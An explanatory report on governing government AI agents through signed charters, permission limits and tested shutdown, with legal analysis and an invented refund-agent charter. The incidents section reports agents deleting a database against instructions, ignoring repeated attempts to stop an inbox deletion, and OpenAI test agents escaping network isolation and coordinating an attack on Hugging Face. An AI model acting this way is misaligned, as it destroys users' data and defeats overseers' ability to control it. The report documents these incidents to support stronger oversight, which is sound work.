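# Charters and tested shutdown for government AI agents

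## What is a government AI agent?

A government AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a public body. An AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, plans the steps of a task and calls on other software to take them, with limited human involvement. Such an agent might check the papers attached to an application, issue a certificate or send a letter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI because an agent can attempt a step that a chatbot can only describe.

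"Agentic AI" is the broader term. In Canadian usage it covers one agent or several working together. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, which a working group of officials from several governments published in September 2026, reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. A system usually involves two organisations: a developer, which builds the model and usually runs it, and a deployer, here a public body, which puts the agent into use.

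Members of the public also use agents, to find out what they can claim or to draft a complaint. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which such AI help may have increased submissions to a public service. A government does not grant those agents their authority and cannot switch them off. An agent that acts for government uses a public body's own powers and accounts, so that body has to decide what the agent may do and how to stop it. The body can set out what the agent may do in a signed document called a charter.

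### From a request to an action

Besides the model, every agent needs a harness, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and turns its output into actions. A tool is a function the harness can call, such as one that searches a calendar or updates a record. Many tools access systems that require proof of identity, so an agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let software use an account or service.

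The model by itself takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, which other software carries out.

In an example from the Canadian guide, an employee asks an agent to schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa and Darren next week. In a typical design, the harness sends that request to the model with the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a few lines of structured text that name one tool, a calendar search, and fill in the three names and a range of dates. No system has been queried yet, and nobody's diary has changed. The harness then reads those lines, presents its credential to the calendar system, runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer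 text back to the model. The model now has the free hours in its input and returns a second request, to create an invitation for Thursday at ten, which the harness also runs. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and instead produces a message for the user, here a note that the meeting is in the diary. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's coding agent.

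Marc got his invitation because the harness ran a function with a working credential. If the harness had refused the second request, or the calendar system had rejected the credential, the model's output would have remained text. A public body can therefore use ordinary software to check, refuse and log requests before anything happens. This is why, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out, even a convincing instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools.

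How much a check at the harness achieves depends on the tool. A calendar function only gives access to calendars, but OpenAI's coding agent can request commands on a computer, which can do almost anything the account and the network permit. It also matters where a tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the deployer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs itself. A council that controls all the code in its own harness may still use tools that the developer runs.

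In at least some products, the harness and the model are separable. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI's harness can work with any model available through a common interface. A deployer could swap the model without changing the permissions, or make the agent much more powerful by giving the same model new credentials. A public body therefore can't learn what the whole agent can do by testing only the model.

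An agent can also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. The sub-agent runs its own loop and may have its own credentials. The Government of Canada asks departments to name someone responsible for both an agent and its sub-agents, and to give each agent a unique ID so that staff can trace its actions. Without such records, an official who stops an agent may not know whether its sub-agents are still running.

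### Advice, approval and acting alone

Software can help schedule a meeting with more or less human involvement, and the Canadian guide sets out four levels. At the lowest, the software suggests free times, and an official picks one and sends the invitations. At the second level, the agent drafts the invitation and waits for approval. At the third, it sends the invitation itself under permissions that a person has delegated, then logs the action and notifies the user. At the fourth, it keeps monitoring the diaries, moves the meeting within set constraints when somebody's availability changes, and refers exceptions to a person. The agent acts alone within limits at both the third and fourth levels, but at the fourth it also decides when to act.

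Officials often speak of keeping a "human in the loop", which FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* defines as a member of staff controlling whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. The same agent can need this control for some actions but not for others. The Government of Canada recommends read-only access where possible, and a human check before an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records. It allows an exception where the expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action.

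An agent's official level can understate what it does. The Canadian guide warns that employees under work pressure may begin to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. An agent that officially only advises would then be making decisions, without any change to its software settings.

### Agents already in public service

Worcestershire County Council in England uses what it calls an AI agent to check the documents submitted with concessionary bus pass applications. Lepone (2026), in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*, reports that the agent flags incorrect photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address, with human oversight before the final decision. On this description, the agent advises the council. In the agent's first eight months, the council used it to process almost 2,500 applications with nearly 7,500 documents, and it detected hundreds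 of problems. These figures come from the council and don't include how many faults the agent missed or wrongly flagged.

In March 2026 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) announced Class ACT, an agent that prepares trademark applications for examination. It assigns each unclassified application to international classes of goods and services, adds codes that make logos searchable, and generates "pseudo marks", extra search entries for names with unconventional spelling. The office says that this work used to take about five months and now takes minutes. *Head of the class*, a USPTO update from the summer, reports that Class ACT had analysed 250,000 applications. Employees still review the results, but examiners and the public can use them almost at once, so a wrong code can apparently circulate before anyone has checked it. Class ACT is therefore closer to acting alone than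 "reviewed by humans" suggests. Its subject matter is narrow, however, and the office's attorneys still carry out the substantive examination. They have a separate tool, Scout LLM, which summarises, researches and drafts.

Ukraine's Diia.AI acts for the state in dealing directly with citizens. It opened on the government's Diia portal in September 2025 with income certificates. A user types a request in plain language and, according to the OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), the certificate arrives in the user's account at once. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports more than 200,000 users and over 6,000 certificates as of March 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) reports that two months later the government brought the agent to its mobile app and added residency certificates for adults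 and children. The ministry does not mention an official who approves each certificate. The agent does much less with traffic fines, for which it sends a notice and a payment link and the citizen pays. The ministry speaks of a "fully-fledged personal agent", but the agent may do only a few things on its own, and a certificate presumably restates what a state register already holds. The service runs on Google's Gemini model and was still in open beta in May 2026.

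### Why limits and a stop belong together

The Government of Canada has added a pair of principles for agents to its earlier principles for generative AI. "Bounded autonomy" means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. "Recoverability" means staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state.

An agent's limits and its shutdown can together cap the damage it does. Suppose an agent can take at most *r* actions an hour, each action can do at most *c* of damage, and *t* hours pass between the first wrong action and the halt. The damage then cannot exceed *r* × *c* × *t*. Limits keep *r* and *c* low, while shutdown and the monitoring that triggers it keep *t* low. To use invented figures, an agent limited to 50 letters an hour can send 200 wrong ones in four hours. If the only limit is a mail system that handles 5,000 an hour,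 the same fault can produce 20,000. The formula applies only if the limits hold and the damage ends when the agent stops. A leaked file can keep doing harm after the halt, which is a reason to keep some files out of the agent's reach altogether.

Limits also fail, often because nobody foresaw a side effect. The Canadian guide gives an illustrative case of an agent meant only to draft replies and route cases in a ticketing system. Certain replies in that system mark a case as closed, so during a surge of work the agent begins to close cases that staff have not dealt with. In the version with proper safeguards, an attempted closure pauses the agent and alerts the team, employees have a one-click stop, and they have already tested the steps for reopening a case. The stop covers the ways of closing a case that the designers had not ruled out.

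Two private-sector incidents show what happens when one half is weak. In the think-tank brief *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) recounts that in July 2025 an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live production database although the user had told it not to. The agent evidently still had the access it needed to do so. In the other incident, an agent began deleting the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and continued despite her repeated attempts to stop it. By her own account, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. If the agent had only had permission to read and draft emails, it could not have deleted any.

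More capable agents may also work around a limit. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cyber-security tests in which its agents should have had no internet access. They found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. Homeland Security Newswire reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence about a bus-pass agent. It does support the Canadian advice to keep the means of stopping an agent outside the agent, and to design systems assuming that agents, tools or credentials may eventually be compromised.

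A stop mechanism is any means of halting an agent, and a "kill switch" is a single control meant to halt it at once. Revocation withdraws the agent's authority, either in law or by cancelling its credentials. A halted agent should end up in a safe state, a condition defined in advance in which it does no further harm. People still need their certificates while the agent is halted, so the public body also needs a fallback, a way to continue the service without it. Many agencies seem to be planning to use agents before preparing to stop them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, more than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, but less than a third have a documented kill-switch procedure. These figures come from the trade press and are best treated as rough.

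### The dispute over human review

Having both limits and a stop in place leaves open whether a person must still approve each action. American officials disagreed about this publicly at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called a human in the loop "untenable" because, after cuts to staff and contract support, "we just don't have the resources anymore," according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would have agents do the work and report back.

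His conditions were that agents have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and run without a person only where the agency has a sound risk-management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside. He also wanted continuous monitoring on zero-trust principles, under which a system checks every request for access, including those from inside the network. He wanted regulation too, and cited railroads and nuclear energy as fields where it had worked.

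Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review. He argued partly from responsibility, saying that whoever gives a gun to a child still answers for the consequences. He also said that AI is making security measures that people had thought extremely secure "meaningless", and that once an attacker is inside, the defence has failed. If he is right, Rojas's conditions of a buffer network and careful monitoring are a weaker substitute for a reviewer than they appear.

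In May, FedScoop quoted Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, who said he saw no option for some uses "but for the human to get out of the loop." One of his agencies, which oversees trucking and bus companies, carries out about 500,000 inspections a year, but there are some 7 million drivers. He wanted agents to take over low-risk steps such as requesting documents. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy answered that her side would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said that it would never replace humans. That is a claim about jobs as much as about approvals, because an agency could keep all its staff and still let an agent send a letter that no employee had read.

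Saini's argument is strongest for large numbers of small, reversible steps, where a reviewer who has only seconds for each item adds little. It is much weaker for a decision to refuse someone a benefit. The Canadian guide calls for technical limits to complement human checks, so it does not support dropping those checks wherever staff are short. It does acknowledge the resource problem, and says departments must plan how much oversight an agent will need, decide who will provide it, and allow for reviewers' fatigue.

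Without the reviewer, who is best placed to notice that something has gone wrong, Rojas's arrangement depends more on the limits and on a stop that works when nobody is watching each action. Monitoring also needs people who understand what they are looking at. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity work at the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, told the same conference that the government lacks enough oversight, or enough ability to understand the technology and what it is doing.

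## Can a public body lawfully hand decisions to software?

A public body needs legal power to take people out of a decision, even if staff shortages may give it a reason to do so. Legislation grants powers to particular offices, and officials may pass those powers on only as the law allows. The public body's legal position is secure when a statute lets a computer decide, or when the software only prepares work for an official. Between those cases, the law is often unsettled.

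England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state, according to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It is unsettled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function, and the Commission plans a project on the subject. New Zealand has no overarching law on automated government decisions either, and its justice minister requested a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

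### Who may use an official's power

An old common-law maxim holds that someone with a delegated power cannot delegate it further. Applied literally, it would make any large department unworkable, because no minister can personally take every decision that a statute assigns to "the minister". British courts deal with this through the Carltona principle, named after a wartime case in which the owners of a factory requisitioned by the government objected that an official had signed the order instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal held that the official's act counted as the minister's. Under Lord Greene's judgment, quoted in the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, courts could still check that the power fell within "the four corners" of what the legislature had given and that officials had used it in good faith.

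Strictly, an official who decides for a minister acts as the minister, not as a delegate, and the minister still answers to Parliament for the result. A department could argue that software is only a tool the official uses, like a calculator. That argument is convincing when an official looks at the case and decides it. When nobody has looked at the case, the department has to argue that whoever set up the system decided every later case in advance, which is a much bigger claim.

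The Carltona principle applies to central government departments, not councils. Under the Local Government Act 1972, an English council may generally pass its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, one of its officers or another council, and a computer program is none of these. Worcestershire's bus-pass agent avoids this problem as long as a member of staff actually makes the final decision.

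In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a US federal appeals court presumed that Congress lets an agency delegate to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. The outsiders in that case were state regulators. An AI agent run by an agency's own staff looks more like a subordinate's tool. If a private developer runs both the model and some of the tools it uses, a challenger could at least argue that the agency has handed its decision to an outsider.

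### When an output counts as a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a leading Australian case in the Federal Court, arose from a letter that the responsible officer hadn't read. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014, the officer keyed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, described as including interest. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. In 2016, the office waived only a small part of the interest.

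All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them still held that the office had not decided to waive the interest, because a decision required both a conclusion on the application and an outward act, and nobody had reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the usual expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown its letter by saying it did not match what the officer had been thinking.

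This case may have limited reach. The letter came from an officer's mistake with a template, and the majority called the circumstances unusual and accepted that its test might not suit every issue. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, draw the broader lesson that an output may not be a decision if no authorised officer has adopted it. If so, a claimant might be unable to rely on an agent's letter granting a benefit, and a court might be unable to review a letter refusing one. The journal article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern meaning of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review.

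Legislation can remove doubt about whether a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. Kerr cites section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an Australian example. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. A decision made under such a provision can still be unlawful for other reasons. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, showed that a court can set aside a debt that has no basis in the statute.

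### Fixed rules and discretion

Pintarich's interest also shows why some steps are easier to hand to software than others. Calculating interest on a debt is arithmetic, so any two officials who do it correctly will get the same figure. But the Australian statute gives the Commissioner discretion to waive interest if, among other grounds, special circumstances make that "fair and reasonable", and two careful officials could disagree about whether they do.

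American law uses the term "ministerial act" for a step that an official performs in a prescribed way without individual judgement. Issuing a certificate that repeats an entry in a register, as Ukraine's Diia.AI appears to do, comes close to this. Discretion, by contrast, exists so that somebody can consider the particular case. In common-law countries such as Singapore, an authority may have a policy if it is willing to make exceptions, but a court can quash a decision if the authority applied its policy rigidly, or if it wrongly let another body decide. An agency that turns its policy into fixed code therefore risks applying it rigidly. If it lets an AI model weigh each case instead, it may be accused of giving away its discretion.

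Blycha and colleagues suggest that a responsible person can exercise judgement in advance by writing clauses that software applies to every act. They compare this to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, since it is fair to attribute the later trades to whoever chose the prices. This account works well for rule-bound steps but poorly for discretion, because an official who settles every case beforehand is doing what the rule against rigid policies forbids. Their proposal partly allows for this, since when a statute reserves an act to an officer, the software would refer it back to that officer.

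In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the act involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning latitude in applying a vague legal term to the facts. Tax and social benefits have their own provisions. Where section 35a applies, using a more accurate model doesn't lift the restriction, which depends on the kind of decision rather than how well the software makes it.

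Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards, and a public body will usually need such a law. Adding a token human signature may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. An agent that only ranks claims could fall under the same reasoning if staff routinely follow its ranking.

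The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule, with effect from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Most significant automated decisions are now lawful under data-protection law if the person can obtain information, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not give officials a general power to delegate to them. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

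### What administrative law can teach

Legislatures have long given power to bodies they don't fully understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the law they developed for this can guide delegation to AI. He writes about using AI to govern AI, for instance to set risk thresholds, but much of his reasoning also applies to ordinary public services. An expert agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and its aims may drift from its original purpose. A public body that relies on an AI agent faces the same two problems.

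Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power, and on questions of major importance it must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating. Caputo infers that a delegation to AI should have a specific and limited purpose, and that it may be best not to allow some matters to be delegated at all. He suggests that people should design the rules for military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely direct and oversee any AI that designs them. In a benefits office, an agent would get almost no guidance from "improve the claims service", but it could follow "ask for a payslip if the file lacks one", and a reviewer could check whether it had.

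Caputo also points out that a court that can't judge whether an agency was right can still check its procedure, including whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards. This is harder with a language model because, when an official asks why it rejected a document, the model generates new text that may be plausible without reflecting what produced the rejection. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out, could eventually provide more assurance than human agencies can. For now, a log of what the agent read and did is more reliable evidence than its explanation.

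The analogy is weakest when something goes wrong. A claimant can sue an agency, a court can order it to act, and a manager can discipline or dismiss an official, but software has no job, money or legal personality to lose. An official who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to take care, and nobody can rely on a program having the same reason. The Law Commission makes the related point that public law developed to hold human officials accountable and that judicial review is not well suited to automated decisions.

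I think the analogy survives this objection, though in a weaker form, because claimants can still sue the agency. But the agency loses the person who took the decision and can explain it. If an agent wrongly refuses 2,000 claims, there may be no member of staff who can give evidence about why. Naming an official who answers for the agent helps in part. It helps much less if that official has no practical way of following what the agent does, since punishing someone for an error they could not have seen will do little to prevent the next one. Limits on purpose and scope therefore need to be tighter for an agent than for a human official doing the same work.

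### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

A lawful delegation can still leave nobody in control of it. In a September 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes five conditions that a delegation to an AI agent should meet.

| Condition | Question to ask | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Can people decide which tasks to delegate, and change or withdraw that decision? | Authority comes from default settings or a broad consent |
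| Bounded scope | Are there clear limits, for example on tasks or spending? | The agent's activity grows beyond what people understood or authorised |
| Intelligible oversight | Can people reconstruct what the agent did and why? | The chain of delegation becomes too complex to follow |
| Contestability | Can people interrupt, challenge or reverse an action? | Nobody can contest an action once the agent has taken it |
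| Preserved human capacities | Do people stay involved enough to supervise and judge? | Constant delegation in the background erodes their involvement |

Mateescu has in mind users who delegate their own affairs, such as travel bookings. The conditions change for a public body, because an official can authorise only what the law permits, while a user can authorise nearly anything that is theirs to decide. Contestability changes even more, because a user can interrupt an agent, but a claimant never chose the agency's agent and has no access to its controls. A public body therefore needs a way for claimants to take the agent's decisions to a person, as well as a way for staff to stop the agent.

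The evidence behind the last condition is thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that found an association between frequent use of AI tools and weaker critical thinking, but acknowledges that the survey did not study agents. The survey also can't show whether either one caused the other. The practical concern doesn't depend on the survey, because staff who haven't processed a claim for two years will probably struggle to spot an agent's errors or take over when it stops.

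### Revocation as a legal act

Authorisation has to include a way to withdraw it. In the common law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, the person represented, called the principal, can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules apply to it only by analogy, but they help identify a problem that switching off the software doesn't solve.

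Revocation ends an agent's actual authority but doesn't automatically end its "ostensible" authority, which is the authority that outsiders can reasonably assume from the principal's own conduct. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained bound to a trader who had no notice of the change. Similarly, if a council revokes its purchasing agent's authority at nine in the morning and the agent places an order at ten, a regular supplier who hasn't heard of the revocation may be able to hold the council to the order.

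Statutory decisions are harder, because appearing to have a power generally doesn't give a public body one that its statute withholds. On appeal, Pintarich tried to add arguments from contract and from estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement that another person has relied on. The Federal Court of Australia refused to consider them because they would have required a different trial with different evidence. It therefore left open whether either argument could have succeeded.

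Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would build revocation into contracts and credentials. An organisation would register each agent and tie it to an identified legal person and to signed legal documents that software can apply. Unlike an ordinary credential, the agent's credential would show whose legal authority the agent acts under, how far that authority extends and whether it is still valid. Software they call a "legal interlock" would check each act against those terms before it took effect.

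The documents would state in advance what triggers revocation, such as a breach, an expiry date, an instruction from the responsible person or an unauthorised update to what the agent has learned. Revocation would invalidate the agent's credentials and any that its sub-agents derived from them, and would alert the systems of other organisations that deal with the agent. If a complete stop would cause serious loss, the terms could narrow the agent's authority instead. The system would record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the organisation could measure the delay. An organisation that missed the alert might still accept the credential until it expired, which is a reason to keep credentials short-lived.

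This is still a proposal, and it lists empirical validation among its open questions. It also acknowledges that a clause can't constrain anything its drafters left out. Parties to a contract could agree that an entry in the register counts as notice of revocation, but whether it binds anyone else would depend on legislation. A benefits claimant who gets a letter won't check a register first. The agency would still have to decide whether to honour letters the agent sent after losing its authority.

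## What does an agent's charter say, and who signs it?

An agent's charter states what the agent may do, for whom, for how long, and who may stop it. The delegating official, a named person, signs the charter and answers for what the agent does under it. If a claimant relies on a letter that the agent sent after losing its authority, the agency needs a record of what that authority was and when it ended, and the charter can provide one.

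No government appears to have published a signed charter for a working agent, although a brief search in English could easily have missed one. That search found only official guidance and blank templates. One anonymous template, *Agent Charter*, has fields for business, product and technical owners, what is in and out of scope, and prohibited actions. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority added descriptions of more than ten real deployments to its framework for agentic AI, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, but these are not the documents that authorised the deployments.

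### An invented charter

The benefits-agency agent in this example is invented, as are its charter and all the figures. The agency miscalculated what some claimants owed after earlier overpayments, so they repaid too much. It now owes about 6,000 of them refunds of up to 200 each in the local currency, with an average of 90. It wants an agent to send these refunds and correct out-of-date addresses.

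The agent may issue refunds of up to 200 each and 10,000 a day, and it may not reduce or end an award. Its access tokens, which are short-lived credentials for the records and payment systems, last 15 minutes. Its charter lasts 90 days. A first draft might look like this:

| Clause | First draft of the invented charter | Failure it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and legal basis | Return money overpaid because of the calculation error, and keep addresses correct, under a named section of the benefits statute | The agency automates work that it has no power to automate |
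| Permitted actions | Correct an address; issue a refund | The agent does anything its software allows |
| Forbidden actions | Reduce or end an award; change bank details; alter its own limits | A side effect or a new tool causes serious harm |
| Data | Names, addresses and repayment records in open cases; no health records | A leak exposes files that the task never needed |
| Money and rate | 200 per refund; 10,000 in any 24 hours; 300 address corrections a day | One fault repeats thousands of times |
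| Approvals | An officer decides every refund above 200 | A large error goes out unchecked |
| Sub-agents | Only for reading documents, each with its own ID and no access to payments | Authority spreads to software that nobody listed |
| Expiry | 15 minutes for tokens, 90 days for the charter | Old permissions stay usable |
| Change control | A new model, tool, data source or relevant law suspends the charter until the official signs again | The agent in use differs from the one the official approved |
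| Records | Every action goes into a log that the agent cannot alter | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |
| Stop-holders | The delegating official, the payments duty manager and the head of IT security, each able to act alone | Staff lose hours looking for someone with authority |
| Safe state | No new actions; unsent refunds wait; awards continue unchanged | The stop itself does harm |
| Fallback | Six officers process refunds by hand | Claimants go without their money |
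| Required tests | A test of the stop before launch and before each renewal | The stop fails when the agency first needs it |
| Signatures | Delegating official, system owner and legal adviser | Nobody answers for the agent |

The purpose clause has to name the provision that lets software make these decisions or, if there is none, the officer who adopts each decision. Mentioning the calculation error also limits the refunds to that error, so a manager can't later use the same authority for goodwill payments.

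The charter needs a list of forbidden actions as well as a short list of permitted ones, because a permitted action can have a forbidden side effect. Suppose that in this agency's system a move to another district triggers a reassessment, which can cut an award. The agent could then reduce an award by correcting an address, much as the Canadian ticketing agent closed cases by drafting replies. The clause on forbidden actions therefore needs to cover results as well as commands, and an officer should handle any address change that would trigger a reassessment.

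A human delegate who saw this problem might stop and ask. Bucci and Lu make the general point in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that automated systems act as far as their rules permit, so ambiguity in the rules has more serious consequences. Their report is an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops technical standards for digital identity.

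The words "in any 24 hours" also matter, because if the limit reset at midnight, an agent that began to malfunction at 11 p.m. could pay out 20,000 by 1 a.m. A token's short life does little to limit this kind of loss, since software can issue 50 refunds of 200 within minutes.

The token's expiry and the charter's expiry deal with different problems. A 15-minute token limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, and how long the agent keeps its access once the agency stops issuing new tokens. Until then, the system replaces each token automatically, so an agent running day and night would use 8,640 tokens in 90 days without anyone deciding whether it should continue. When the charter expires, somebody has to make that decision.

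An agency depends partly on the developer to control changes to an agent. The Government of Canada asks departments to reassess an agent's risks when its tools, data sources, permissions, scope or legal framework change. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), a voluntary guide for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, adds changes to models and prompts to that list. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the agency may learn of a new version only if its contract requires notice. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that an agency "may be buying functionality while surrendering control" if its contract has weak terms on logs, change notices and intervention.

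Sidney also wants someone inside each agency to be able to halt or narrow a system without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. The invented charter gives three people this power. Whether they use it may depend on the fallback clause, because a duty manager who knows that nobody can take over the refunds has a reason to wait. Digital NSW advises agencies to test manual takeover in realistic conditions before launch. The safe state is simpler here because the agent can't change awards, and regular benefit payments continue whether or not it runs.

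The head of payments is the delegating official in the invented agency. Digital NSW recommends an owner from the business side for an agent that automates a customer-facing process, and an IT owner for one that automates infrastructure. The head of payments also holds the power to issue refunds, and an official without that power could not validly delegate it. The legal adviser signs to confirm the legal basis, and the system owner signs to accept the job of implementing the terms.

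### The US authorization to operate

Senior officials at US federal agencies already sign authorizations to operate for computer systems. An authorization to operate is a formal decision that a system may run despite its remaining risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

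The authorizing official first receives a package containing the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The official then analyses the risk with the agency's senior security officer and, where the system handles personal data, its senior privacy official. A representative may do some of this work, but NIST does not allow the authorizing official to delegate accepting the risk.

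The written decision gives the terms and conditions, the end date and any events that should trigger an earlier review. The system's owner acknowledges and implements the terms, and the official keeps checking that the owner complies. If the risk later becomes unacceptable, the official can require further action or deny the authorization. An official at a customer agency can accept the risk of a shared or cloud service through a shorter "authorization to use". This could suit an agent whose developer runs the model.

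Much of the invented charter could go in an authorization's terms and conditions, which can include any limit on a system's operation. But the authorization process is designed to judge security and privacy risk, and even a secure agent can refund the wrong person. NIST's list of what an authorization decision should contain has no separate items for what a system may do in the agency's name, the legal authority for those acts, or who can stop the system. An official could therefore sign a complete authorization without considering any of these.

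The usual authorization term is also long for an agent. A template from the IRS, the US tax agency, authorizes a system for three years, although the official can change the end date if concern about the system's security grows. Agencies with strong continuous monitoring may replace the end date with regular reviews. A developer could replace an agent's model several times in three years, and the agency would have to make a new authorization decision only if it had listed a model change as a trigger.

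*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, identifies a related gap in NIST's newer work on AI agents, which covers how to manage credentials but not when a delegated task should end if the credentials are still valid.

Repeating the whole authorization process every 90 days would be a mistake. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief mainly about military software, reports that the process has a reputation for being ineffective, slow and duplicative. An agency would go through about twelve 90-day charters in the time the IRS template allows for one authorization. Renewal therefore has to be much lighter than the first approval, and could focus on what has changed and what the logs show.

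### How Canada and Australia compare

Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum to the government's AI technical standard on 4 June. The addendum deals with agents and, like Canada's guide, covers many of the subjects in the invented charter. Both governments want a person to be accountable for what an agent does, even when it acts alone.

Canada's guide is stronger on what happens when that person is absent. The Government of Canada asks for a designated delegate during absences and a way to pause an agent when its ownership is unclear. Unless the department has explicitly transferred responsibility, it should pause, reassign or deactivate an agent when the owner leaves. Users should also see a label such as "read only" and a short, plain-language list of what the agent can and cannot do.

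The Australian addendum covers technical design in more depth than Canada's guide, including how to build a stop mechanism. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* tells agencies to give each agent a unique identity, prevent agents from assigning themselves access, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Agencies must also map each switch to an operational control, so it should be clear what pressing it will do.

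The invented agent might satisfy the Australian addendum but not Canada's guide. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* mentions processes that enable human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, which leaves agencies some room to decide which actions qualify. Canada's recommended human check covers spending, and its exception for low-impact, easily reversed actions is unlikely to apply because a wrong refund of 200, though perhaps a small loss to the agency, is not easy to recover from someone on benefits. A Canadian department would probably need an officer to release each day's refunds.

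The two governments also differ on what to record. Australia suggests capturing an agent's reasoning, for example by prompting the model to "think step-by-step". Canada focuses on recording the tools used, the time, the outcome and any approvals, which are more useful for checking whether an agent followed its charter. Canada's guide provides for regular audits and for retiring agents that a department no longer needs, but it does not require an expiry date, so it is less strict than the 90-day limit.

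### Testing the draft

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's threat model helps find gaps in the draft because it covers systems that work as designed and still act wrongly. Bucci and colleagues call this "the valid request made for an invalid reason." They argue that authority fails when a system does not properly bound, attest, enforce, authenticate or interpret it. Each failure gets worse with time because circumstances can change between when someone grants authority and when an agent uses it.

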